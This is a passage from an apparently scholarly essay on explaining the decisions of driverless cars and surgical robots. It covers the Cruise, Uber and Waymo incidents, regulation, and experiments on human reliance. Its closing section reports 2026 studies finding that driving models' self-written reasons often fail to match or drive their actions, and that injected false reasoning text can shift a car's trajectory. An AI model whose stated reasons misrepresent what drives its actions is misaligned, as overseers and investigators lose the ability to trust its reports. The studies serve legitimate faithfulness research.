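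People can still judge the car's conduct without knowing the network's reasons. It more than doubled its speed while a pedestrian was in its lane on a crosswalk, and Koopman quotes a California rule requiring drivers to slow down in that situation. The record also helps people check Cruise's claim that its car "unavoidably struck her". According to Exponent's figures, as Koopman reports them, the car would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, but it sent the braking command about half a second later.

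The authorities punished Cruise mainly for what it failed to tell them, which could be established without interpreting a neural network. Quinn Emanuel, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*), and the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

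Secrecy, rather than complexity, still keeps outsiders from checking everything. The published version of Exponent's analysis leaves out details such as the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her.

An end-to-end model would have produced only a trajectory towards the kerb, with no log entry labelled "side impact". Engineers could have replayed collisions and found that the car drove off after some and stayed still after others. But they would have had trouble telling whether the network had misclassified the collision, failed to detect it, or never learned to wait after one. Fixing each fault would take different training data, and only the first resembles the fault Cruise repaired.

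### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations.

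Waymo had an explanation within weeks. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

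Engineers identified this in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The new software prioritized staying still for a bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Engineers could find the fault because the software contained a judgement they could read, that the car was impeding another vehicle, and because the trouble began with a particular release. Engineers can run the same recordings through the releases before and after a change. If the software's components are separate enough, they can also put the old prediction component back into the new release and see whether the car stays behind the bus. Waymo does not describe the tests it ran.

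With an end-to-end model, engineers could still have compared the two releases and found that only the newer one passed buses. But retraining may have changed every parameter, so the comparison would not have revealed a conflict between courtesy and the law. They could have retrained the car to stop for buses without learning that it might also misjudge when it was blocking a fire engine.

The violations continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more in November and asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished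 installing the remedy. The agency wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

No published evidence establishes that Waymo had misunderstood its own network. In one of the later incidents, a person made the decisive mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

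The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The exchange with the assistant explains why the car set off, but not why it needed the assistant's input or why one wrong answer was enough to make it move. The November update dealt with cars whose software judged that they were in the way, so it probably could not have prevented this failure. Waymo may have correctly identified the fault it repaired but left others in place.

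The software update may have helped considerably even though most of the violations NHTSA counted came after it. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025, so its cars ran it for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Roughly 38 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened its query. If the cars met as many buses each week as before, the update could have prevented three-quarters of the violations that would otherwise have happened in those 38 weeks, and slightly more than half of the total would still have come after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Without the dates of the individual incidents, outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

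Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 suggest what a company can do before it knows the cause of a failure. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). After problems around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes (Waymo, 2026). It began lifting the restriction in late June, nine days after it started updating the software.

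### What the rules require

In all three cases, investigators relied heavily on data that the companies had designed their systems to keep. As of late 2026, several rules require some kind of record, but few require a reason for an individual decision.

| Rule | Records | Reasons | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorders | Speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash | None | Compulsory in new cars in the EU |
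| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Only what triggered an entry, such as the driver turning the wheel | In force |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A recorder for automated driving, and reports on safety in use | The manufacturer's case that the whole system is safe | Finalised in 2026, not yet in effect |
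| US crash reporting order | Reports of certain crashes, with a written description | None for the software's decisions | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs | None | Postponed; does not apply directly to cars |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use | Enough for users to interpret the output | Postponed; does not apply directly to cars |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None | The AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Covers neither cars nor surgical robots |
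| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the level a developer chooses | At the higher levels | Voluntary |

An ordinary event data recorder in Uber's car would have shown that it was going at about 45 mph and hardly slowed. The recorder required by Regulation 157 would also have shown that the automated system was in control, which is often the first thing a court needs to know. Neither would have contained the changing labels. California requires driverless cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and to keep it for three years. Thirty seconds would easily have covered the events in Tempe and most of what mattered in San Francisco. But to replay them, investigators would also need the exact version of the software the car was running.

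The new UN regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the road. The argument concerns the design as a whole, so it might explain why the manufacturer expects the car to detect pedestrians in the dark without explaining why the car failed to detect a particular pedestrian.

American crash reports don't have to explain the software's reasoning either. The recall form has a box for the cause of a defect, but Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", and Waymo left the box empty. Although both companies described the mechanism elsewhere on the form, a company that had no explanation could presumably have filed much the same document, describing what its cars did and promising new software.

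The EU AI Act does not yet fill this gap for cars. It regulates "high-risk" AI and mentions logging, transparency and explanation, but it mostly leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules, so those requirements may reach cars later and indirectly. For the systems the Act does cover, the EU has postponed the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

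Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects them. It applies to listed uses such as hiring, credit and education. Someone refused a bank loan may therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car does not.

IEEE 7001, the published version of the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described, comes closest to requiring a system to log the reasons for its decisions, because its higher levels of transparency for accident investigators include those reasons. But no law makes developers choose those levels. Investigators would also have to test any reasons that a learned policy logged before accepting them as evidence.

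### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study robot ethics, proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant details of the robot's internal state so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. The Tempe case supports their proposal, because without the record of labels and predicted paths, the NTSB would have had video of the car failing to brake but not the reason it failed.

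For an end-to-end model, a black-box recorder is more valuable for replaying an accident than as an account of it. Nobody can read the numbers that make up a neural network's internal state, so recording more of them would not help by itself, but engineers could use them in experiments. They could change one value at a time to see whether the decision changed. In principle, the recorder wouldn't have to store these values. If it kept the inputs, their exact timing, the software version and any random numbers that the model used, engineers could recompute every internal value later.

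Control over the data is a more serious difficulty. The working group behind the NTSB's automation report on the Tempe crash had three members: an NTSB investigator, a representative of Uber and a representative of Volvo, which built the car. Uber provided the data. Such cooperation is normal in American accident investigations, and investigators may need a developer's help to read its files, but it means the company under investigation supplies the evidence and helps interpret it. A 2015 federal law gives the data in a car's event recorder to the car's owner or lessee. This protects the privacy of ordinary drivers, but it also protects robotaxi companies, which usually own the cars they operate.

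Privacy is also a problem for bystanders, because a robotaxi's cameras film everyone it passes, and its records would include people who never agreed to ride in it. Keeping only the data from around a collision, as California requires, reduces the problem but would miss most school bus violations, which involve no collision. Regulators would have to define other events that make a car save its data, such as passing a bus with its stop arm out, and a car that failed to recognise the stop arm would not save the data. The cameras on the Austin buses recorded such events independently.

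### Who is responsible, and who pays

The software's errors were only one factor in the Tempe crash. The NTSB's final report found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact if she had been watching the road. It also criticised Uber for removing a second operator from its test cars, rarely checking what the remaining one was doing, and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests. The pedestrian had crossed illegally, and drugs may have impaired her judgement.

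Phone records, videos and company procedures supported these findings. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The explanation of the software still mattered to the company's share of responsibility, because it showed that the failure was foreseeable. The software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks, but Uber put the car on a road where people could walk and relied on one person to make up for it.

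Compensation can require even less explanation. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under such a law, the woman in San Francisco would need to show that the car had injured her, but not why its software had recorded a side impact.

The EU's new product liability rules address opacity. They treat software as a product and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume the point in question, as long as the person shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

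These rules are strong evidence that responsibility can be settled even when a machine is opaque. Legislators can decide in advance who bears the loss when the cause remains unknown. Making the manufacturer liable gives the company with the best access to the software a reason to investigate. But someone may still need to know the cause after the victim has been paid. An insurer that wants to recover its payment has to know whether to pursue the carmaker, a sensor supplier or the company that employed a remote assistant. In the January school bus incident, it would matter a lot whether the car had recognised the stop arms from its own camera images before a person in Michigan told it that the signals were off.

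## Whether explanations help people supervise a robot

Courts and repair teams use explanations after something has gone wrong. Many advocates hope they will also prevent harm, by helping the person in charge rely on a robot when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Several research teams have tried to test that claim on people.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on a machine, and it can be misplaced. Appropriate reliance means depending on the machine when it is right and stepping in when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust while making reliance less appropriate.

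Suppose a surgical robot proposes 1,000 cuts, of which 900 are in the right place, and a surgeon accepts or overrides each one. These invented figures compare the surgeon's choices without explanations and with a fluent sentence justifying every cut:

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right (900 cuts) | 720 without explanations, 855 with them | 180 without, 45 with |
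| Robot is wrong (100 cuts) | 40 without, 80 with | 60 without, 20 with |

With the sentences, the surgeon accepts 935 cuts instead of 760, and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But twice as many bad cuts get through. A simple measure of appropriate reliance is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

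A perfect supervisor would have a $D$ of 1, and one who accepted cuts at random would have 0. Here $D$ falls from $0.80 - 0.40 = 0.40$ to $0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$.

The surgeon makes 125 mistakes with the explanations instead of 220, because there are far fewer needless overrides. The explanations prevent 135 needless overrides but let through 40 more bad cuts, so they do net harm if a bad cut is more than $135/40 \approx 3.4$ times as harmful as a needless override. If an override takes half a minute and a bad cut can damage a bile duct, the surgeon is better off without the explanations.

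In real experiments, too, trust has risen without an improvement in performance. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent’s Explanation Style*, had 46 people work with a software agent on a simulated search and rescue task. When the agent adapted its explanations to the person's role as team leader, people trusted it more and were more satisfied, but the team did no better and people were no more aware of the situation.

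Surveys measure only people's attitudes. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, 40 of 53 surgeons agreed that they would be confident relying on clinically validated AI tools during surgery. That confidence may be sensible when a tool has been validated, but it doesn't show how many of the surgeons would notice when the tool was wrong.

### Cars that announce what they are doing

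In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, some students heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing.

The team compared six measures of the students' driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only one differed between groups, the number of times the car strayed over the edge of the road. Students who heard only what the car was doing strayed 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard why, a large gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. But students who heard only the reason drove no better than those who heard nothing, so the experiment is better evidence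 against announcing actions without reasons than it is for giving explanations instead of saying nothing. With six measures, there was about a 6% chance that at least one would show a difference this strong by luck.

Hearing a reason raised the students' ratings of the car on words such as "helpful" and "reliable" by more than half a standard deviation. Koo and colleagues also report that students felt worst when they heard both messages, although the printed averages are inconsistent with the paper's description of the scale.

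The car braked only for real hazards, so the students never had a wrong decision to override and had no chance to show appropriate reliance.

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied how wrong explanations affect people's opinions of a car that drives well. They showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives, each in three versions with identical driving. For example, when the car slowed for a pedestrian, it gave the right reason in one version, said it was slowing for a cyclist in another, and said it was merging right because of a cyclist in the third.

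| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | Would rely on the car rather than take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.16 | 6.38 | 36.5% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.68 | 3.13 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.84 | 2.20 | 16.0% |

The car drove correctly every time, so these results concern only the top row of the surgeon's table. Wrong explanations made people more inclined to override the car, but they were giving opinions about videos, and nobody took control. Everyone heard some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

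The loss of confidence may have been rational. If the explanation was faithful, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist would be a real warning sign, but a passenger can't tell whether an explanation is faithful.

### Two surgical experiments with different winners

The evidence from surgery is better because researchers can compare people's answers with a known correct one. Two experiments from 2024 tested AI help on still images from operations and had conflicting results about who benefits.

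Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, studied an operation to remove a tumour at the base of the brain through the nose. Surgeons have to find the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, and avoid the nearby carotid arteries. Six medical students, twelve trainees and six experts each outlined the sella on six images. They then saw an AI model's outline, without any explanation, and could change their own.

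The team scored each outline with the Dice measure, which compares the area $A$ that a person marked with the correct area $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If both areas cover 100 pixels and share 75 of them, the score is 75%. The students' score rose from 66.2% to 78.9%, while the experts' rose only slightly, from 73.4% to 74.5%. The AI also made some outlines worse. The students' scores fell on 22.2% of images and the experts' on 16.7%. These figures are approximate because the paper counts more changed scores than changed outlines.

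With the AI's help, the students scored higher than the experts. The experts may have ignored good advice. But the same procedure produced both the correct outlines and the model's training data, so people may have scored higher partly because they drew the sella the way the model does. Even two consultants who outlined the same images reached only 85.2% agreement.

Williams, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition*, asked people whether an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, was visible in 15 images from brain surgery. A group of 230 neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and operating room nurses answered unaided. Nine months later, a group of 118 answered with a model's help. They saw the model's answer and a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced that answer, and knew that the model had been 81% accurate in earlier tests.

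In this study, the most senior neurosurgeons benefited most from the model's help. Those without it were right 77% of the time and those with it 92%, while the figures for nurses were 65% and 70%. The model alone scored 87%, so the senior neurosurgeons who had its help must have done more than copy it.

The published counts are detailed enough to estimate $D$ for the 12 senior neurosurgeons who had help. The model missed an aneurysm in two images and was right about the rest. All 12 neurosurgeons answered both of those images, giving 24 answers. They made only five errors across all the images that contained an aneurysm, so they disagreed with the model in at least 19 of those 24 answers. In the 156 answers about images the model classified correctly, they disagreed with it between 9 and 14 times. That puts $D$ between 0.73 and 0.91, which is very good. The nurses, given the same help, disagreed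 with the model in 100 of their 320 answers about images without an aneurysm, although it had classified all of those images correctly.

A high $D$ doesn't prove that the heat map helped. Some of the neurosurgeons would have spotted the two missed aneurysms on their own, and a surgeon can agree with a model without relying on it.

Two studies of AI for surgical video had divergent results. *A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary on both, argues that differences in trust and transparency critically shaped the AI's impact. That may be right, but the studies can't establish it, or show that experts use AI better when it explains itself, because their designs also differed. Khan and colleagues tested the same people before and after, on a drawing task. Williams and colleagues compared different people on a yes-or-no question, without assigning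 them to groups at random, and showed the heat map together with the model's answer and accuracy. The accuracy figure alone could have persuaded experts to take the model seriously. A fairer test would show every surgeon the model's answer and also show the heat map to a randomly chosen half of them.

A randomised trial gives some reason to think that help can sometimes harm experts' performance. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of operations in which an injury had occurred, with or without AI markings of the anatomy. In one video, surgeons with an advanced certificate recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the markings and 84.6% without. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is speculative that the markings distracted experienced surgeons. The trial tested markings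 rather than explanations, but an explanation on the same screen would also take up some of the surgeon's attention.

### Why an explanation can make supervision worse

An explanation takes time and attention. The longest message that Koo and colleagues used, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", lasts nearly three seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, and a driver who needs to act has to do so while still listening. Koo and colleagues suspect that the double message upset drivers because they had to take in the car's action and the state of the road at once.

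An explanation is wasted on a driver who already knows the reason. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, point out that a driver who has seen a pedestrian step out gains nothing from hearing about it, but the same words may be critical for one who hasn't. They propose tracking the driver's gaze and explaining only what the driver has missed. The design is sensible but untested, and people can look straight at something without taking it in.

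Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust in automated cars only if people heard them before the car acted. "Explanations after the fact don't seem to do much," said Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, in DBusiness' *Report trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. But in an emergency, the car often has no time to explain beforehand.

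Persuasion is the most serious problem because the supervisor may not notice it. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI's explanations and believe the system. In Kaufman's own experiment, wrong explanations lowered confidence instead, probably because anyone watching the video could see that the cyclist mentioned in the explanation was actually a pedestrian. People can reject a bad explanation if they can check it against something else, but a medical student looking at an unfamiliar operation often has nothing to check it against.

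A short calculation shows how much a convincing explanation ought to change someone's mind. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time, and that its explanation sounds convincing in 95% of the cases when it is right and in 90% of the cases when it is wrong. After hearing a convincing explanation, the supervisor should believe that the robot is right with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.90} = 0.905$$

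A convincing explanation raises the probability that the model is right by half a percentage point. A model that writes fluently will sound convincing almost regardless of whether it is right, so its fluency should hardly count as evidence. If the explanation sounded convincing in only 20% of the wrong cases, the probability would rise to 97.7%, and an unconvincing explanation would be a useful warning.

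An explanation helps a supervisor only if it tends to look worse when the robot is wrong. A surgical robot could give the explanation "I am cutting here because this is the safe plane" for any cut, but a surgeon can check "I would cut 4 millimetres lower if this fold were a vessel" by looking at the fold. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an experiment with 286 people, offers some support for counterfactual explanations like the second, which describe what would have changed the decision. It compared several types of explanation, including probability scores, decision trees and written reasons, with no explanation, and the results favoured counterfactuals. The experiment used both objective and subjective measures, but it concerned AI agents in general, so it is only indirect evidence about robots.

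### Training, better timing and showing uncertainty

Defenders of explanation can reply that these are design failures. A driver could learn how the car tends to behave before setting off, and a surgeon could ask for information only when there is time to use it. A robot could also display an estimate of how likely its decision is to be right, instead of giving reasons for it.

Training avoids the time problem. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) taught people how two simple simulated robots behave and then tested whether they could predict the robots' moves in new surroundings. One robot was a taxi that had to deliver a package on a small grid. It lost a point for each move and more for driving through mud. The learners saw coloured squares instead of mud, so they couldn't guess the rule from everyday knowledge.

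A well-chosen example narrows down the rewards and penalties that guide a robot's decisions. If the taxi takes two extra moves to avoid one muddy square, the penalty for mud must be at least two points. If it drives through mud elsewhere rather than take five extra moves, the penalty is at most five. After both examples, a learner can predict that the taxi will make a one-move detour but not a six-move one, and can't be sure about a three-move detour. Narayan found that people who worked backwards from behaviour to penalties in this way made the best predictions. People also remembered the policy better over time if they had seen the robot take a wrong route and put their reasoning into words as they predicted its actions.

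Prediction is a proper measure of performance, and a supervisor who can predict a robot's behaviour knows when to watch it closely. But the taxi's behaviour followed from a short list of penalties, whereas a driving network has no such list. Narayan notes that earlier studies found a limit to how well people learn complicated policies from examples. Software updates are another obstacle, because a driver trained on one release may have wrong expectations of the next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of a system that learns and changes, and that training time may be limited.

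Surgery already offers an example of better timing. In a first trial on patients, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) displayed an AI outline of the sella on a second screen during pituitary operations. The screen stayed off until the team pressed a foot pedal, and another pedal added a confidence score such as "Sella: 92%". The system worked in six of eight operations, and a start-up fault stopped it in the other two. The surgeon wasn't significantly distracted, and the AI caused no complications. These results are encouraging about timing, but the trial was small and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the display improved decisions.

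Surgeons seem to want to see how certain a model is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026), 47 neurosurgeons rated mock displays on a five-point scale. A map of the model's certainty averaged 4.18 and a certainty score 4.08, while a heat map of the regions that influenced the model's output came last at 3.62. The surgeons also ranked both certainty displays clearly above an outline with no explanation. But they judged drawings with invented values on a single image, so the results are evidence about preference, not safety.

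A confidence score can also be high when the model has missed much of a structure. In the live operations, the system calculated the score by averaging the model's probabilities over the area it had marked as a given structure, so the parts it missed would not have lowered the score. In testing before the first operation, the model found only 13.6% of the carotid arteries' area, and a high score could have appeared beside an artery that was mostly unmarked. The team later expanded the training data and added the arteries to the display. Surgeons would still need to know that the score covers only the area the model has marked.

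### Who should get explanations while the robot works

The case for explaining in real time is strongest when people face a difficult judgement and have enough time to make it. Astronauts on a long mission, for example, may have to diagnose a fault without waiting for Earth to answer. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested people diagnosing spacecraft faults with advice from an AI agent. They did markedly worse when the evidence was ambiguous, and more advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. The experiment is more useful than most of the driving research because it measured performance as well as trust and satisfaction.

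*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a moving spaceflight simulator. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately for each type. Separate measures are important because people may prefer a type of explanation that slows them down.

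The evidence supports giving surgeons information when they ask for it during a pause, especially an outline of what the robot has identified. However, the measured benefits come from seeing the AI's answer, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of seeing its reasons. Students and trainees also need practice with cases where the AI is wrong, because they changed their outlines most often.

A driver supervising a car should get a short reason before a manoeuvre if there is time, and an alarm if there isn't. Longer explanations belong in training. Passengers who can't take control may still find it comforting to know why the car has stopped, but the car's safety shouldn't depend on telling them.

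Remote assistants may have more to gain from explanations than passengers or drivers, because they often advise a car that has already stopped. None of these experiments involved them. A company could test whether explanations would prevent mistakes like the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. It could slip recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' work. Half of the assistants would see only the car's question, and the other half would also see what the car had detected and its level of confidence. The company could then calculate $D$ for each group.

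## The reasons that driving models state for themselves

In the driving experiments, researchers wrote the explanations and chose whether to make them right or wrong, but a vision-language-action model writes its own. Shortly before a swerve, it may produce the sentence "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and an investigator would naturally take the truck as the reason. During 2026, several teams tested whether such sentences are related to how the car moves.

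### How the text can reach the trajectory

The models in these tests write their reasoning before they plan a trajectory, so the text could in principle affect the movement. How directly it can do so depends on the model's design.

AutoVLA, a research model, has the shortest route from reasoning to movement. Its vocabulary contains both ordinary words and a fixed set of short vehicle movements. It writes its reasoning in words, then generates movements in the same way, computing each one from everything that came before, including the reasoning.

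ORION, another research model, answers questions about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. Its language model then processes the images and the three answers again and condenses them into a set of numbers. A separate planner generates the trajectory from those numbers without receiving the written answers.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence giving the reason for a driving decision. The language part stores intermediate numbers for each piece of the images and the sentence as it processes them, and the action decoder uses these numbers as it refines the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* points out that people who label driving videos have often watched the whole recording, so their explanations can cite events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA's own training collection ties each sentence to one driving decision and its causes.

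Training of this kind teaches a model what a good explanation sounds like, but it doesn't force the action decoder to use the explanation, because the decoder also draws on the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that when text and trajectory both come from the same visual features, the text may only explain the action after the fact. It adds that speeding a model up may preserve the driving improvements from training on written reasoning but lose the connection between the reasoning and the action.

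### Changing the reason and leaving the road alone

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its plan by rewriting the reasoning and letting the model plan again. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. They kept the images and the car's recent motion the same in every comparison. The Alpamayo-R1 weights they downloaded had been trained only with imitation learning, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

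The team measured how far the trajectory moved as the average distance between matching positions before and after the edit:

$$d = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert p'_t - p_t \rVert$$

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The team therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the movement that this caused:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

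For comparison, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives the results in metres for 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public collection, and 349 from NVIDIA's own recordings.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Dots instead of text | Another scene's decision | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
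| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's trajectory moved further when dots replaced its stated reasoning than when the reasoning gave the opposite decision. ORION's trajectory hardly moved when a rewrite of its reasoning reversed the decision. Both models seem to need something in the place where the reasoning goes, but the content makes little difference.

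Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory changes when the meaning of its stated reason changes. Swapping left and right in that reason had a larger effect than any other change of meaning in any of the four models. For example, "nudge left" was rewritten as "nudge right", and the truck's stated position was switched to match. On average, such rewrites moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres, or 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

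Manalu and colleagues call this a weak coupling. Whether 19% is weak depends on the edit. Reversing a nudge should move the car only a metre or two, and the trajectories ended an average of 2.1 metres further apart than after a paraphrase, about what a nudge would produce. But the rewrites could also turn a stop into driving on. At 10 metres per second, a car that keeps going covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of the plan, while one that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops after 17. If the text fully controlled the car, such an edit would move the endpoint by 47 metres, and one in twenty would be enough to produce the whole 2.1-metre average. So the text probably doesn't control whether Alpamayo 1.5 stops, though it may have a real effect on small sideways movements.

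The column for deleted text shows that Alpamayo 1.5 planned almost the same trajectory without any sentence as it did with a paraphrased one. A false sentence can push the car off course, but the true one seems to add little to what the model already gets from the images and the car's motion. Editing the sentence can therefore show that text is able to influence the car, but not that the original sentence was needed.

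### Meaningless words and a pedestrian who wasn't there

Researchers at Uber ran a similar test in the CARLA driving simulator and got results that look quite different. In *VLADriveBench*, they first checked whether the text matched what the car did with its speed. ORION did best, with a match in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% when a stopped car 10 to 20 metres ahead blocked the lane. The mismatch is partly harmless, because Alpamayo tends to slow down early and it keeps writing that it should slow down when it is already crawling.

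ORION's good score turned out to mean very little when researchers replaced its text. They took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive along an empty street. This reduced the distance the car planned to cover in three seconds by 0.43 metres on average. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.42 metres. A text of the same length that only repeated the word "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on that street, had nearly twice the effect of the original passage.

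A passage that described a pedestrian blocking the lane and gave an instruction to stop made ORION's plan 0.19 metres longer. In complete drives with this passage, the car's average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. An investigator reading ORION's logs would still find that the text matched the driving nearly every time, presumably because the same images produced both.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved more sensibly. On the empty street, the team replaced its reasoning with "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." The distance planned for the next two seconds fell by 0.346 metres. If the car braked steadily over those two seconds, its braking rate $a$ would follow from

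$$\tfrac{1}{2}a \times 2^2 = 0.346 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.17 \text{ m/s}^2$$

That is barely noticeable, and far weaker than braking to a stop for a pedestrian. But the model makes a new plan about ten times a second, and the researchers inserted the sentence each time. After 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 14.9 metres less than it would have without the sentence. This corresponds to steady braking at about 0.86 metres per second squared, five times the rate in a single plan. The small reductions probably built on each other, since each new plan started from a slightly lower speed. A sentence telling the car to accelerate made the plan 0.08 metres longer, so that effect was also in the right direction.

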